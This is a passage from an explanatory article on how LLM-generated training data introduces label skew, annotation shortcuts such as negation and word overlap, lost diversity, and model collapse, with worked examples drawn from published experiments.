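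These errors could also cause negation to go missing during filtering, even if the generator writes enough of it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 generated questions contain negation, and that the generator answers 40% of these wrongly but 5% of the others. A filter that discards every wrong answer leaves 60 questions with negation and 855 without, so the share of negation falls from 10% to 6.6%. A developer would have to count negation before and after filtering to detect this loss.

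## How do gaps in label coverage become shortcuts?

If nearly all the negated sentences in a generated dataset are labeled as contradictions, a model trained on it can learn that "not" means contradiction, however much negation the dataset contains. This rule is a shortcut, because it gives the right answers on the training data but wrong answers on many real sentences. Human-written datasets contain such clues too, but Proebsting and Poliak found stronger ones in data from three language models. It is less clear how often ordinary generated data makes a model more dependent on shortcuts, because the most direct experiment found no consistent effect.

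### Skewed counts and missing combinations

The simplest fault in labels is that some have far fewer examples than others. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) showed GPT-3 groups of five human-written sentence pairs with the same label and had it write another pair of the same kind. Human annotators then reviewed 118,724 generated pairs, about 39,600 for each intended label, and decided the final labels. The finished dataset has only 16,142 contradictions. The annotators discarded fewer than 11,000 pairs in total, so they must have given many of the intended contradictions a different label.

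In the training set, 15% of the pairs are contradictions and 48% are neutral. If the wording of a new pair fits both labels equally well, a model trained on this set should favour neutral by about 3 to 1. Hosseini and colleagues point out that a developer can correct for this by dropping examples of the common labels or by weighting the examples during training. For three labels, the weight is 1/3 divided by the label's share of the data, or 2.2 for each contradiction and 0.7 for each neutral pair. They didn't need to correct their own data. Their generator had learned from a balanced human dataset, and its output was 35.4% entailment, 31.1% contradiction and 33.5% neutral.

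Weighting can't fill a gap in label coverage, because a count of zero stays zero under any weight. The homogeneous version of the 1,000 sentence pairs has almost perfectly balanced labels, but "not" occurs in every contradiction and in no other pair.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with "not" | 0 | 0 | 333 |
| Pairs without "not" | 334 | 333 | 0 |
| Probability of the label if "not" is present | 0 | 0 | 1 |
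| Probability of the label if "not" is absent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If 111 pairs of each label contained "not" instead, all six probabilities would be about 1/3, and the word alone would not help predict the label. Real contradictions may well contain more negation than real entailments, so "not" is a shortcut only to the extent that it predicts the label better in the training data than in the real task.

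A model comes to rely on the shortcut because training does little to change the model once the shortcut predicts the labels. The loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that guesses among three labels has a p of 1/3 and a loss of 1.10. Once it has linked "not" with contradiction, p might be 0.99 for the contradictions, and the loss 0.01. Each example corrects the model in proportion to 1 − p, which has fallen from 0.67 to 0.01. The 333 contradictions barely change the model after that, although it has learned nothing about how "not" changes a sentence's meaning.

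If a few examples break the pattern, the model can still reduce its loss by comparing the hypothesis with the premise, but by less. If 94% of the examples with "not" were contradictions, as in Proebsting and Poliak's Mistral data, and the rest were split evenly between the other two labels, a model that knew only this statistic would have an average loss of 0.27 on these examples. That is about three quarters lower than the 1.10 it would have if it gave all three labels equal probability.

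### Writing the text first or the label first

Whether a dataset ends up with skewed counts or stereotyped wording depends partly on the order of generation. In theory the order shouldn't matter, because the probability of a text and a label together is

P(text) × P(label | text) = P(label) × P(text | label)

If a developer has the generator write the texts first and labels them afterward, the developer gets whatever mix of labels those texts happen to have. Fixing the label first lets the developer choose P(label), but the generator then tends to write the most typical text for that label.

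Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write 52,445 instructions, with inputs and answers, and then trained GPT-3 on the result. When GPT-3 wrote the input before the answer, it often wrote inputs that fit the same label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. For the 11,584 classification instructions, the researchers therefore had GPT-3 list the possible labels first and then write an input for each. They still list the difficulty of producing balanced labels as a limitation of the method.

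When a prompt specifies the label, the wording of the generated example can give that label away. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Bonatti and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate examples for BoolQ, a test in which a model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. The prompt specified the answer each question should have. Many of the questions contained words such as "not", "only" or "significant", which hinted that the answer was no, as in "Did the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involve one rover?"

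Li and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rephrase each question as a web search, without showing it the answer. They trained a classifier on each set of 1,000 examples and tested it on real BoolQ questions. The last column gives the score when, instead of rephrasing the original questions, they added 100 real examples to them.

| Content of the prompt | Questions with hint words, before → after rephrasing | Macro-F1, before → after rephrasing | Macro-F1 with 100 real examples |
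|---|---|---|---|
| A topic | 230 → 208 | 0.19 → 0.77 | 0.75 |
| One real example | 131 → 74 | 0.38 → 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Three real examples | 90 → 30 | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Five real examples | 57 → 28 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.75 |

Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to the hint words, but the table only partly supports this. When the prompt included a topic, the score quadrupled even though most hint words remained. With three or five examples, more than half the hint words disappeared, but the score fell slightly. Rephrasing may have removed other clues, or made the questions more like the real ones, which come from web searches. The effect of the 100 real examples is more consistent, perhaps because they included questions in which the usual clues pointed to the wrong answer.

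Label-first generation doesn't always produce such hints. Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that specified the answer in the same way but included no topic or examples. Only 11 of its 1,000 questions contained hint words, and the classifier scored 0.71 without any rephrasing, even though this set was the most repetitive.

### Human writers leave the same clues

People also fall back on stereotypes when they have to write for a given label. The crowd workers who wrote SNLI were given a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test examples correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a later human-written dataset that covers several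 genres, it reached 52% to 54%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" indicated contradiction. Entailed hypotheses used general words, such as "animal" for a dog, while neutral ones added a purpose or a detail. Length was a clue too, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. The workers probably picked up some of these habits from their instructions, whose sample hypotheses included "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral.

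To test whether models that also receive the premise rely on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three such models was right on 93.4% of SNLI's easy examples but only 72.7% of the hard ones. The hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, so shortcuts don't necessarily explain the whole difference. The 2025 paper *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI* recommends comparing a model's accuracy with the hypothesis-only score, since guessing is too low a baseline. In its tests, a small model scored 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone.

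Deleting the examples that cause a shortcut can create another one. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in entailments and neutral pairs, so it becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues recommend balancing such words across the labels instead. Adding counterfactual pairs can do this.

### Guessing labels from generated hypotheses

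In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers did even better on generated data than on SNLI. They also tested each classifier on the other datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the BERT-based classifiers.

| Trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral 7b | Tested on GPT-4 |
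|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral 7b | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The classifier trained on human hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses than on other human ones. GPT-4's hypotheses evidently contained many of the same clues as the crowd workers' hypotheses, but more consistently. Copying probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words with the SNLI hypotheses for the same premises and labels.

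No single word accounts for these scores. "Not" occurs in only about 6% of Mistral's hypotheses, so a rule based on it would not help with the other 94%. However, a simple classifier that used only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the generated datasets, while on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

Some of the clues came from the prompt. Its sample neutral hypothesis contained the word "someone", and Llama 2 then used that word in 4,092 hypotheses, almost all of them neutral. A developer who includes one example per label may therefore be giving the model a stereotype to repeat for each label.

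Newer datasets have similar problems, even when their labels are perfectly balanced. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 test sets using six features of the answers that measure negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. On TruthfulQA, which pairs a true answer with a false one for each of 790 questions, a classifier using only these features was right 68.9% of the time. Without the count of negation words, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negation isn't purely a shortcut here, because the questions concern common misconceptions, which the true answer often denies.

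The clues were stronger in MedHallu, a medical test set that pairs conclusions from research papers with false answers written by a language model. The classifier scored a random correct answer above a random false one 82% of the time, compared with 59% for SNLI's labels.

Namjoo and colleagues reduced the clues in TruthfulQA by removing whole pairs of answers, which keeps the labels balanced, and measuring the remaining clues as they went. This brought the classifier's performance close to chance but removed 40% of the questions.

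### Role swaps and word overlap

A hypothesis-only test can't detect shortcuts that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. One such shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. It gives the wrong answer for role swaps, such as the premise "The judge called the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge".

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set designed to detect this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, all with full word overlap, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that remain plausible when the roles change, so a model can't reject a swap just because it sounds odd. They also combined neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment, because it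 was often unclear which of the two applied.

Training on MultiNLI rarely penalizes the overlap shortcut, because 2,158 training pairs support it and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut for everything else. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set but got every role swap in HANS wrong. Crowd workers answered 76% of a sample from HANS correctly, with about the same accuracy on both labels.

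The models' failures probably came more from their training data than from limits in their abilities. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to MultiNLI, the same kinds of model generally did very well on HANS. But a model that ignores word order still failed where the order mattered.

Even this repair could create a new shortcut. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues left out pairs in which a passive premise entails an active hypothesis, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". The added data still contained passive premises labeled non-entailment. BERT then got all the entailed passives wrong, probably because it had learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

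### Does generated data strengthen the shortcut?

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected generated data to make the overlap shortcut worse. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI to write a premise and hypothesis for a given label, and generated 1.8 million pairs. They then took other copies of the model, which had already trained on between 0 and 391,722 human-written pairs, and trained them further on one of three kinds of data:

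- human-written pairs from MultiNLI
- a random sample of the generated pairs
- a deliberately biased selection of generated pairs, in which every entailment had full word overlap and no other pair did.

Each set had equal numbers of the three labels and contained 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs.

Given enough examples, the ordinary generated data improved accuracy on MultiNLI about as much as the human data did. On HANS, it usually helped less or did more harm than the human data, but the difference was smaller than Zhang and Pavlick had expected. Only the model that had started with 20,000 human-written pairs showed the pattern they had predicted, gaining accuracy on MultiNLI and losing it on HANS. The model that had started with the full MultiNLI set also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss didn't grow steadily with the amount of generated data. As expected, the biased selection pushed accuracy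 towards zero on overlapping pairs that were not entailments.

The amount of word overlap in the data helps explain these results. The table shows how many pairs of each label had full word overlap. The last column is the share of these pairs that would be entailments if all three labels were equally common.

| Data | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment share of overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
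| Human-written | 1.64% | 0.05% | 0.13% | 90% |
| Generated | 3.85% | 0.12% | 0.24% | 91% |

The last figure for the generated data is 3.85/(3.85 + 0.12 + 0.24), or 91%. Overlap was more than twice as common in generated entailments as in human-written ones, but it was also about twice as common under the other labels, so the shortcut was hardly more reliable than in the human-written data. A random sample of 73,080 generated pairs would contain about 940 pairs that support the shortcut and 90 that contradict it, compared with 400 and 45 in a human-written sample of the same size. The biased selection of that size had 24,360 supporting pairs and no contradicting ones. The experiment doesn't cover the wide range between the random generated sample and the biased selection, so it doesn't show how much bias a model can tolerate.

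The generator had also learned from nearly 400,000 human-written pairs, which probably explains why its output matched their balance so closely. Developers often prompt a post-trained model with a few examples at most. Proebsting and Poliak did this, and their data had much stronger clues than the human original. Zhang and Pavlick's result therefore applies best to generators fine-tuned on good human data. They also tested only one model and one family of shortcuts.

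Generated data can reduce a model's reliance on the overlap shortcut. A model trained on WANLI scored 11% higher on HANS than one trained on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. But WANLI is far from ordinary generated data, because Liu and colleagues based their prompts on pairs that were difficult for an earlier model, and people assigned the final labels.

A clue can also be too weak to matter, at least in a short training run. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, studied 700,000 multiple-choice questions in which the correct option comes from a real document and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model could find the answer by recognising generated text, just as style can be a shortcut in dialogue data. But the differences in style were small. A classifier using five surface statistics ranked a real option above a generated one only 56% of the time.

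Xin trained one small model on the original questions and another on a version with all the options reworded to remove the difference in style. Both models then answered reworded questions, with and without one of the original wrong options restored. Restoring it lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points for the model trained on the original questions and by 2.7 for the other, so training on the original questions had not made the model more easily misled by style. However, the difference between the two drops is about five of the 900 test questions, and Xin trained each model only once, for 60 steps. Both models also scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the reworded questions, so they may not have trained long enough to learn the task or the shortcut.

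## What does a model lose by training once on uniform data?

A model trained on homogeneous data can become less accurate, fail on rare inputs, or write less varied text. Each loss can occur without the others. For example, if most real complaints are about parcels, a classifier trained only on parcel complaints may score well overall yet misread nearly every complaint about rude staff.

Most experiments measure only average accuracy or how well the trained model predicts human text. By these measures, generated data usually trains a worse model than the same amount of good human data. Mixtures of the two do much better, and in pretraining they often beat web text alone.

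### More topics in pretraining

In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of topic coverage. They had GPT-4o write textbook passages about 100,000 or 300,000 topics taken from Wikipedia, with 10, 20 or 30 passages per topic. They then pretrained models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of real text plus one of the generated sets, repeating the passages so that each set came to 4.5 billion tokens. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on instructions and tested them on eight benchmarks of common sense and language understanding.

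With 20 passages per topic, tripling the number of topics raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. But it also tripled the number of passages, so the models trained on each one fewer times. It is fairer to compare two sets of 3 million passages each.

| Model | 100,000 topics, 30 passages each | 300,000 topics, 10 passages each |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, pretrained | 50.50% | 50.65% |
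| 350 million parameters, fine-tuned | 51.96% | 52.38% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, pretrained | 55.06% | 55.30% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 58.20% | 58.03% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. One of the eight benchmarks, COPA, has only 100 questions, so a single answer changes the average by 0.125 points. The generated text was also about an eighth of the training mixture, and 100,000 topics is already a wide range. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a dataset that repeats a few dozen subjects.

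Chen and colleagues report a clearer relationship across all their datasets, including some for which they varied the style and intended reader of the passages. To score diversity, they had a language model sort ten random texts at a time into clusters, divided the number of clusters by the number of texts per cluster, and averaged the result over 5,000 draws. Models trained on datasets with higher scores tended to be more accurate. However, the datasets also differed in their prompts and generators, so diversity may not be the only reason.

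When the researchers increased the weight of 12.9 billion generated tokens in training, accuracy rose until the tokens counted as 20 billion, then dropped sharply once they counted as more than 34 billion. At the highest weight, 50 billion, the model saw each generated token about four times, so repetition may explain the drop.

### The missing tail

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, found a larger loss by looking at different kinds of text separately. They pretrained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 50 billion tokens, varying the share of generated text from zero to 100%. The human text came from Dolma, a large public corpus, and the generated text came from Cosmopedia, which Mixtral 8x7B wrote.

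They then measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 30 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The table shows four of the 22 kinds of human text tested, along with the model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

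| Share of generated text | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, European Parliament | 30.7 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 56.3 | 129.8 |
| Perplexity, Enron emails | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 67.0 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | 24.3 | 25.9 | 27.6 | 30.7 | 46.1 |
| Perplexity, medical research papers | 15.5 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.9 | 23.9 |
| Average accuracy | 41.7% | 40.7% | 41.6% | 41.2% | 40.3% |

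When the model was trained only on generated text, its perplexity on the parliamentary proceedings more than quadrupled, but its average accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The drop in accuracy was small partly because a model this small could hardly do worse on some of the benchmarks. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, all five versions scored between 49% and 53%. The proceedings are also an extreme case, because they include many European languages and Cosmopedia is in English. The emails are a better example of what a model loses when its training text consists of textbooks, stories and blog posts.

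To find out why the generated text trained a worse model, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to compute the perplexity of the training texts. Human texts had perplexities from 1 to over 100, while nearly all the generated ones were below 14. Some two-word sequences also occurred much more often in the generated text. The researchers conclude that it lacks the long tail of human writing. That is a reasonable reading, but not all high-perplexity texts are valuable. Some cover rare subjects or have unusual styles, and others are broken web pages.

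A second model, OLMo with 237 million parameters, performed about as well when trained on the generated texts that most resembled human ones as when trained on unselected ones. Filtering can change the proportions of a dataset but can't add texts the generator never wrote.

### Why mixtures often help anyway

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, the largest comparison of generated and natural pretraining text, reached a more favourable result. It covers more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Mistral 7B generated the synthetic text by either rephrasing web pages or writing new textbook chapters from outlines based on web pages. The paper compares the trained models' loss on human text from 14 domains and Wikipedia.

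In large training runs, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone had no such advantage, and textbooks alone did notably worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds textbooks remained behind.

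Rephrasing probably does less harm than writing new textbooks because the pages keep their original subjects. The results also depend on the human text used for comparison. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* used an unfiltered web crawl, which a language model can improve a lot. The Dolma corpus is cleaner, so replacing part of it with generated textbooks does more harm. This may be why GPT-2 got slightly worse with 25% generated text while larger models gained from a similar share.

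Models trained on the mixtures had lower losses than the model trained on the web crawl, even though the web crawl had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to those of the test texts. Coverage still mattered for individual words, because losses were higher on words that were common in the test texts but rare or absent in a training set, such as the Danish "hvor". No training set covered all the common words.

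Niklaus and colleagues measured accuracy as well as loss of variety. In their main experiments, they had Gemma 3 1B rewrite good-quality web pages in various formats and trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens. The table gives its average score on 12 benchmarks. A model trained on DCLM, the best web corpus they tried, scored 13.77.

| Format of the rewritten pages | Generated text only | Half generated, half web |
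|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four mixtures beat the web corpus on average, but only the mathematics problems also beat it without added web text. The averages also include losses on individual tests. With a better generator, the mixture containing tables scored 18.72 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 7.66, below DCLM's 9.25. Adding web text restored much, but not all, of the everyday knowledge that models lacked after training on generated text alone.

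Uniform wording may also have made some of the generated text less useful. In a set of 1,000 mathematics documents from Qwen 3, all followed the requested format and 115 had the same opening. SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times, but just 68% of its documents contained a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's data nevertheless scored higher, averaging 16.55 across the four formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's output. Another possible reason is that SmolLM2's own fine-tuning had included rewriting text. Across their experiments, the correlation between format consistency and the trained model's performance was only −0.29.

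The best proportion of generated text is still uncertain. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports a best proportion of about 30% for rephrased text. Niklaus and colleagues found 60% to 80%, but they used different source text and measured benchmark scores instead of loss. Larger models may need more natural text. According to *K2-Horizon*, generated mathematics and instruction-style data help small models quickly but then stop adding much, while web text becomes more useful as models grow.

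### Does more diversity always help in fine-tuning?

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, used GPT-4o to generate two datasets, each in seven versions ranging from least to most diverse. The first dataset had 32,291 questions and answers about long documents, and they reduced its diversity by replacing up to 30 questions per document with paraphrases of other questions. The second had 30,000 five-sentence stories, based on 20 to 10,000 topics depending on the version. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and measured the loss on human-written examples.

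In the main experiment, more diverse data generally gave a lower loss, but every generated version did worse than the same amount of human data. Generated stories did worse even when they had a higher share of distinct five-word sequences than the human stories.

This may be because extra variety is less useful when it consists of subjects that the real task doesn't contain. The human stories came from ROCStories, a collection about everyday events, while GPT-4o's topics included "Demon King", "Espionage" and "Dystopia". As the number of topics rose from 20 to 10,000, the KL divergence between the generated and human stories grew from 2.45 to 3.02. For the questions, which had to be about the same documents as the human ones, it never exceeded 0.012.

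The results were less consistent when Zhu, Lin and colleagues changed the amount of data. With smaller sets of questions, GPT-2 got worse as diversity increased, while the 1-billion-parameter model improved and then got worse. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 was too small to learn from such varied questions about long documents.

Adding generated questions to about 2,200 human ones generally improved the models, and the less diverse questions often helped more. But once 80% of the data was generated, the 1-billion-parameter model got worse. Adding generated stories to 2,000 human ones gradually made the models worse. The researchers conclude that moderately diverse data can help when human examples are scarce, as long as it resembles the real task.

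Measuring loss on human-written text favours human training data, because a low loss requires the model to predict the exact words a person wrote. A model could give a good ending to a story and still have a high loss. The GSM8K experiment described earlier scored only final answers, and there a model trained on generated problems was more accurate than one trained on the originals.

### Varied style can matter more than varied topics

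For some tasks, a classifier may need varied writing styles more than varied subjects. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write conversations between customers and a chatbot. The classifier's task was to recognise what the customer wanted, such as changing a booking.

They generated 1,000 conversations with each of four kinds of prompt. The first gave only the customer's aims. The second added topic details, such as the destination and the number of travellers. The third specified a writing style, such as slang, short keywords or blunt commands, and the fourth specified both topic details and style. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and DistilRoBERTa, on each set and tested them on a travel company's data and on a public dataset.

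| Conversations vary in | Company data, Llama | Company data, DistilRoBERTa | Public data, Llama | Public data, DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither topic nor style | 66.0% | 63.4% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Topic | 71.5% | 59.5% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| Style | 75.1% | 66.2% | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| Both | 72.2% | 67.1% | 77.4% | 78.5% |

Varying the style helped in all four comparisons, while varying the topic helped Llama and hurt DistilRoBERTa. The gain from varying the style was larger on the company's data, perhaps because its customers write in more varied ways than the crowd workers who wrote the public dataset.

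Abbasiantaeb and colleagues think varied style prevents the model from using style as a shortcut. To test this, they used generated examples for two classes and human examples for all the others. The average F1 score on those two classes was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when every class had generated examples. If the model had learned to recognise the two classes by GPT-4.1 mini's style, it would miss messages from real customers, who don't write that way. A developer who generates examples only for the classes that lack human ones could create this problem.

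The experiment doesn't show that topics are unimportant in general, because the list of customer aims already fixed the main subjects, so the topic details mostly changed names and numbers. A dataset that left out an entire aim, such as cancelling a booking, would lose far more than one that never mentioned Portugal. The study also covers only one task and one generator.

### Replacing most of the human examples

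A few human examples can make a large difference. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on eight datasets, four for answering questions and four for checking whether a passage supports a claim. They kept the total number of examples fixed and replaced an increasing share of the human ones with examples written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each based on a real passage.

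Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones reduced performance only slightly on every dataset, but replacing the last 10% reduced it considerably. Ashok and May then examined that last 10% more closely, using 5,000 training examples for seven of the datasets and 500 for the smallest. Models trained on 97.5% generated data (125 human examples in the larger sets) did reliably better than models trained on generated data alone. The pattern also held with GPT-4 as the generator and with Mistral 7B as the downstream model.

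They also estimated how much generated data would have the same effect as 200 extra human examples. They first fitted a curve to the performance y of models trained on x generated examples:

y = a₀ + a₁ log x

If adding the human examples raised performance to y*, the equivalent number of generated examples is

x* = exp((y* − a₀)/a₁)

Because the curve is logarithmic, each further gain requires multiplying the data. If a₁ is 1 point, an improvement of 3 points takes about 20 times as many generated examples. Ashok and May estimated that 200 human examples were worth more than 17,000 generated ones for WANLI and about 200,000 for FairytaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories. They warn against taking these numbers literally, since the curve may not hold that far beyond the data.

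Homogeneity is only one possible reason for the effect. The generated questions and answers were longer than the human ones and copied more words from the passages, so a few human examples may have taught the model the kind of answer the test required. This is more likely because the test data came from the same source as the human training data. WANLI is also unusual because most of its "human" examples came from GPT-3, so their value can't lie in purely human phrasing.

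The generated questions were more varied in one respect, since human annotators mostly asked about the beginning of a passage and GPT-3.5 Turbo asked about all parts of it. The real passages also supplied varied subjects, which may be why replacing 90% of the examples reduced performance so little. Results might be worse if the generator had to invent its own passages.

### What average scores can hide

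If rare cases make up 2% of a test set and a model's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy drops by only 1.2 points. A gain of 1.3 points on the other cases would hide that loss, and a test set with no rare cases wouldn't show it. BERT is a real example. It did well on an ordinary test but got every role swap in HANS wrong.

Few of these experiments looked for such losses. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, and Zhu, Lin and colleagues reported the average loss on each task. Ashok and May did compare the errors of models trained on human data with those of models trained on generated data, but found no general pattern. The separate scores for emails, parliamentary proceedings and individual words are more informative, although a kind of text that is rare in the training data isn't necessarily rare in use.

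Generated data can also help with rare cases if the developer knows about them and asks for more examples. In the travel company's human data, more than half the examples belonged to one class, and four classes had fewer than 35 examples each. When Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained Llama on their full generated dataset, its accuracy was lower than after training on the human data (76.5% versus 84.3%), but its macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, was higher (0.788 versus 0.728). DistilRoBERTa did worse on both measures when trained on the generated data.

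### Does the trained model write less varied text?

A model's output can become less varied even as its accuracy improves, as happened with the Think version of Olmo 3. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found narrower output after fine-tuning across several models and benchmarks. They attribute this to the model neglecting patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. Homogeneous data should make the neglect worse, because it contains fewer unusual examples.

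Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow the output, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments with survey answers and computer programs in which some models were too repetitive at first and others too varied. Fine-tuning on more examples brought both groups closer to the diversity of the target data. By the same logic, a model trained on homogeneous data would produce homogeneous output because it was imitating its examples correctly.

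This is plausible, but comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning can't establish it, because fine-tuning may make a model's output less varied whatever the data contains. A better test would be to fine-tune copies of the same model on equally accurate datasets, one narrow and one varied, and compare the diversity of what they write.

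## What happens when training is repeated over generations?

When a downstream model generates the next dataset, that dataset also lacks whatever the model has lost. For example, a developer might train a model on human text, use it to generate a new dataset, train a second model on that dataset, and so on. If no human text is added after the first round, rare content disappears and the text eventually gets worse. Researchers call this model collapse. Mode collapse happens within a single model, but it speeds up model collapse.

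Researchers broadly agree that models collapse when each generated dataset replaces the last. They disagree about how much human data is needed to prevent collapse, partly because they define it differently.

### Losing rare examples by chance

Even a perfect model would lose rare content in this way. Suppose each dataset has n examples and each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. If a subject makes up a share p of the data, it is absent from the next dataset with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A subject with one example has a share of 1/n, so it disappears with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% for any large n. Its share is then zero, and no later model in the chain can produce it again.

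The overall loss of diversity is easy to calculate too. Let xᵢ be the share of subject i, and measure diversity as the probability that two randomly drawn examples have different subjects:

D = 1 − Σ xᵢ²

In the next dataset, the share of subject i has a mean of xᵢ and a variance of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)/n. The expected square of a random number is its squared mean plus its variance, so the expected sum of squares is

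Σ xᵢ² + Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)/n = Σ xᵢ² + D/n

Expected diversity therefore falls from D to D − D/n, which is D(1 − 1/n). After t generations it is D(1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

Suppose the original dataset has 1,000 customer complaints. Ten common subjects have 90 complaints each, and 100 rare subjects have one each.

| Generation | Rare subjects left, on average | Expected diversity D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human data) | 100 | 0.919 |
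| 1 | 63 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 47 | 0.917 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.910 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.831 |

After ten generations, 84 of the rare subjects are gone, but D has fallen by only 1% because it depends almost entirely on the common subjects. A developer who monitored only D would miss the loss. More data slows the loss. With 10,000 complaints, including ten about each rare subject, about 82 of the 100 rare subjects would remain after ten generations.

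If the process continues for long enough, only one subject remains. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that each subject's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. Chance alone doesn't favour common subjects on average, because although a rare subject usually dies out, it occasionally grows enough to balance those losses. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) also finds that collapse always occurs in a simple statistical language model without any bias if the model trains only on generated data.

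### Losing them through bias

Real generators do favour typical text, which causes a second kind of loss. Suppose 90% of the sentences about doctors and patients have the usual roles and 10% swap them. If the choice of roles depends on a single word and each generator samples at a temperature of 0.7, every generation raises the odds in favour of the usual roles, initially 9 to 1, to the power 1/0.7. The share of role swaps falls from 10% to 4.2%, then 1.1%, then 0.17%. Adding a top-p of 0.95 would remove the swaps in the first generation.

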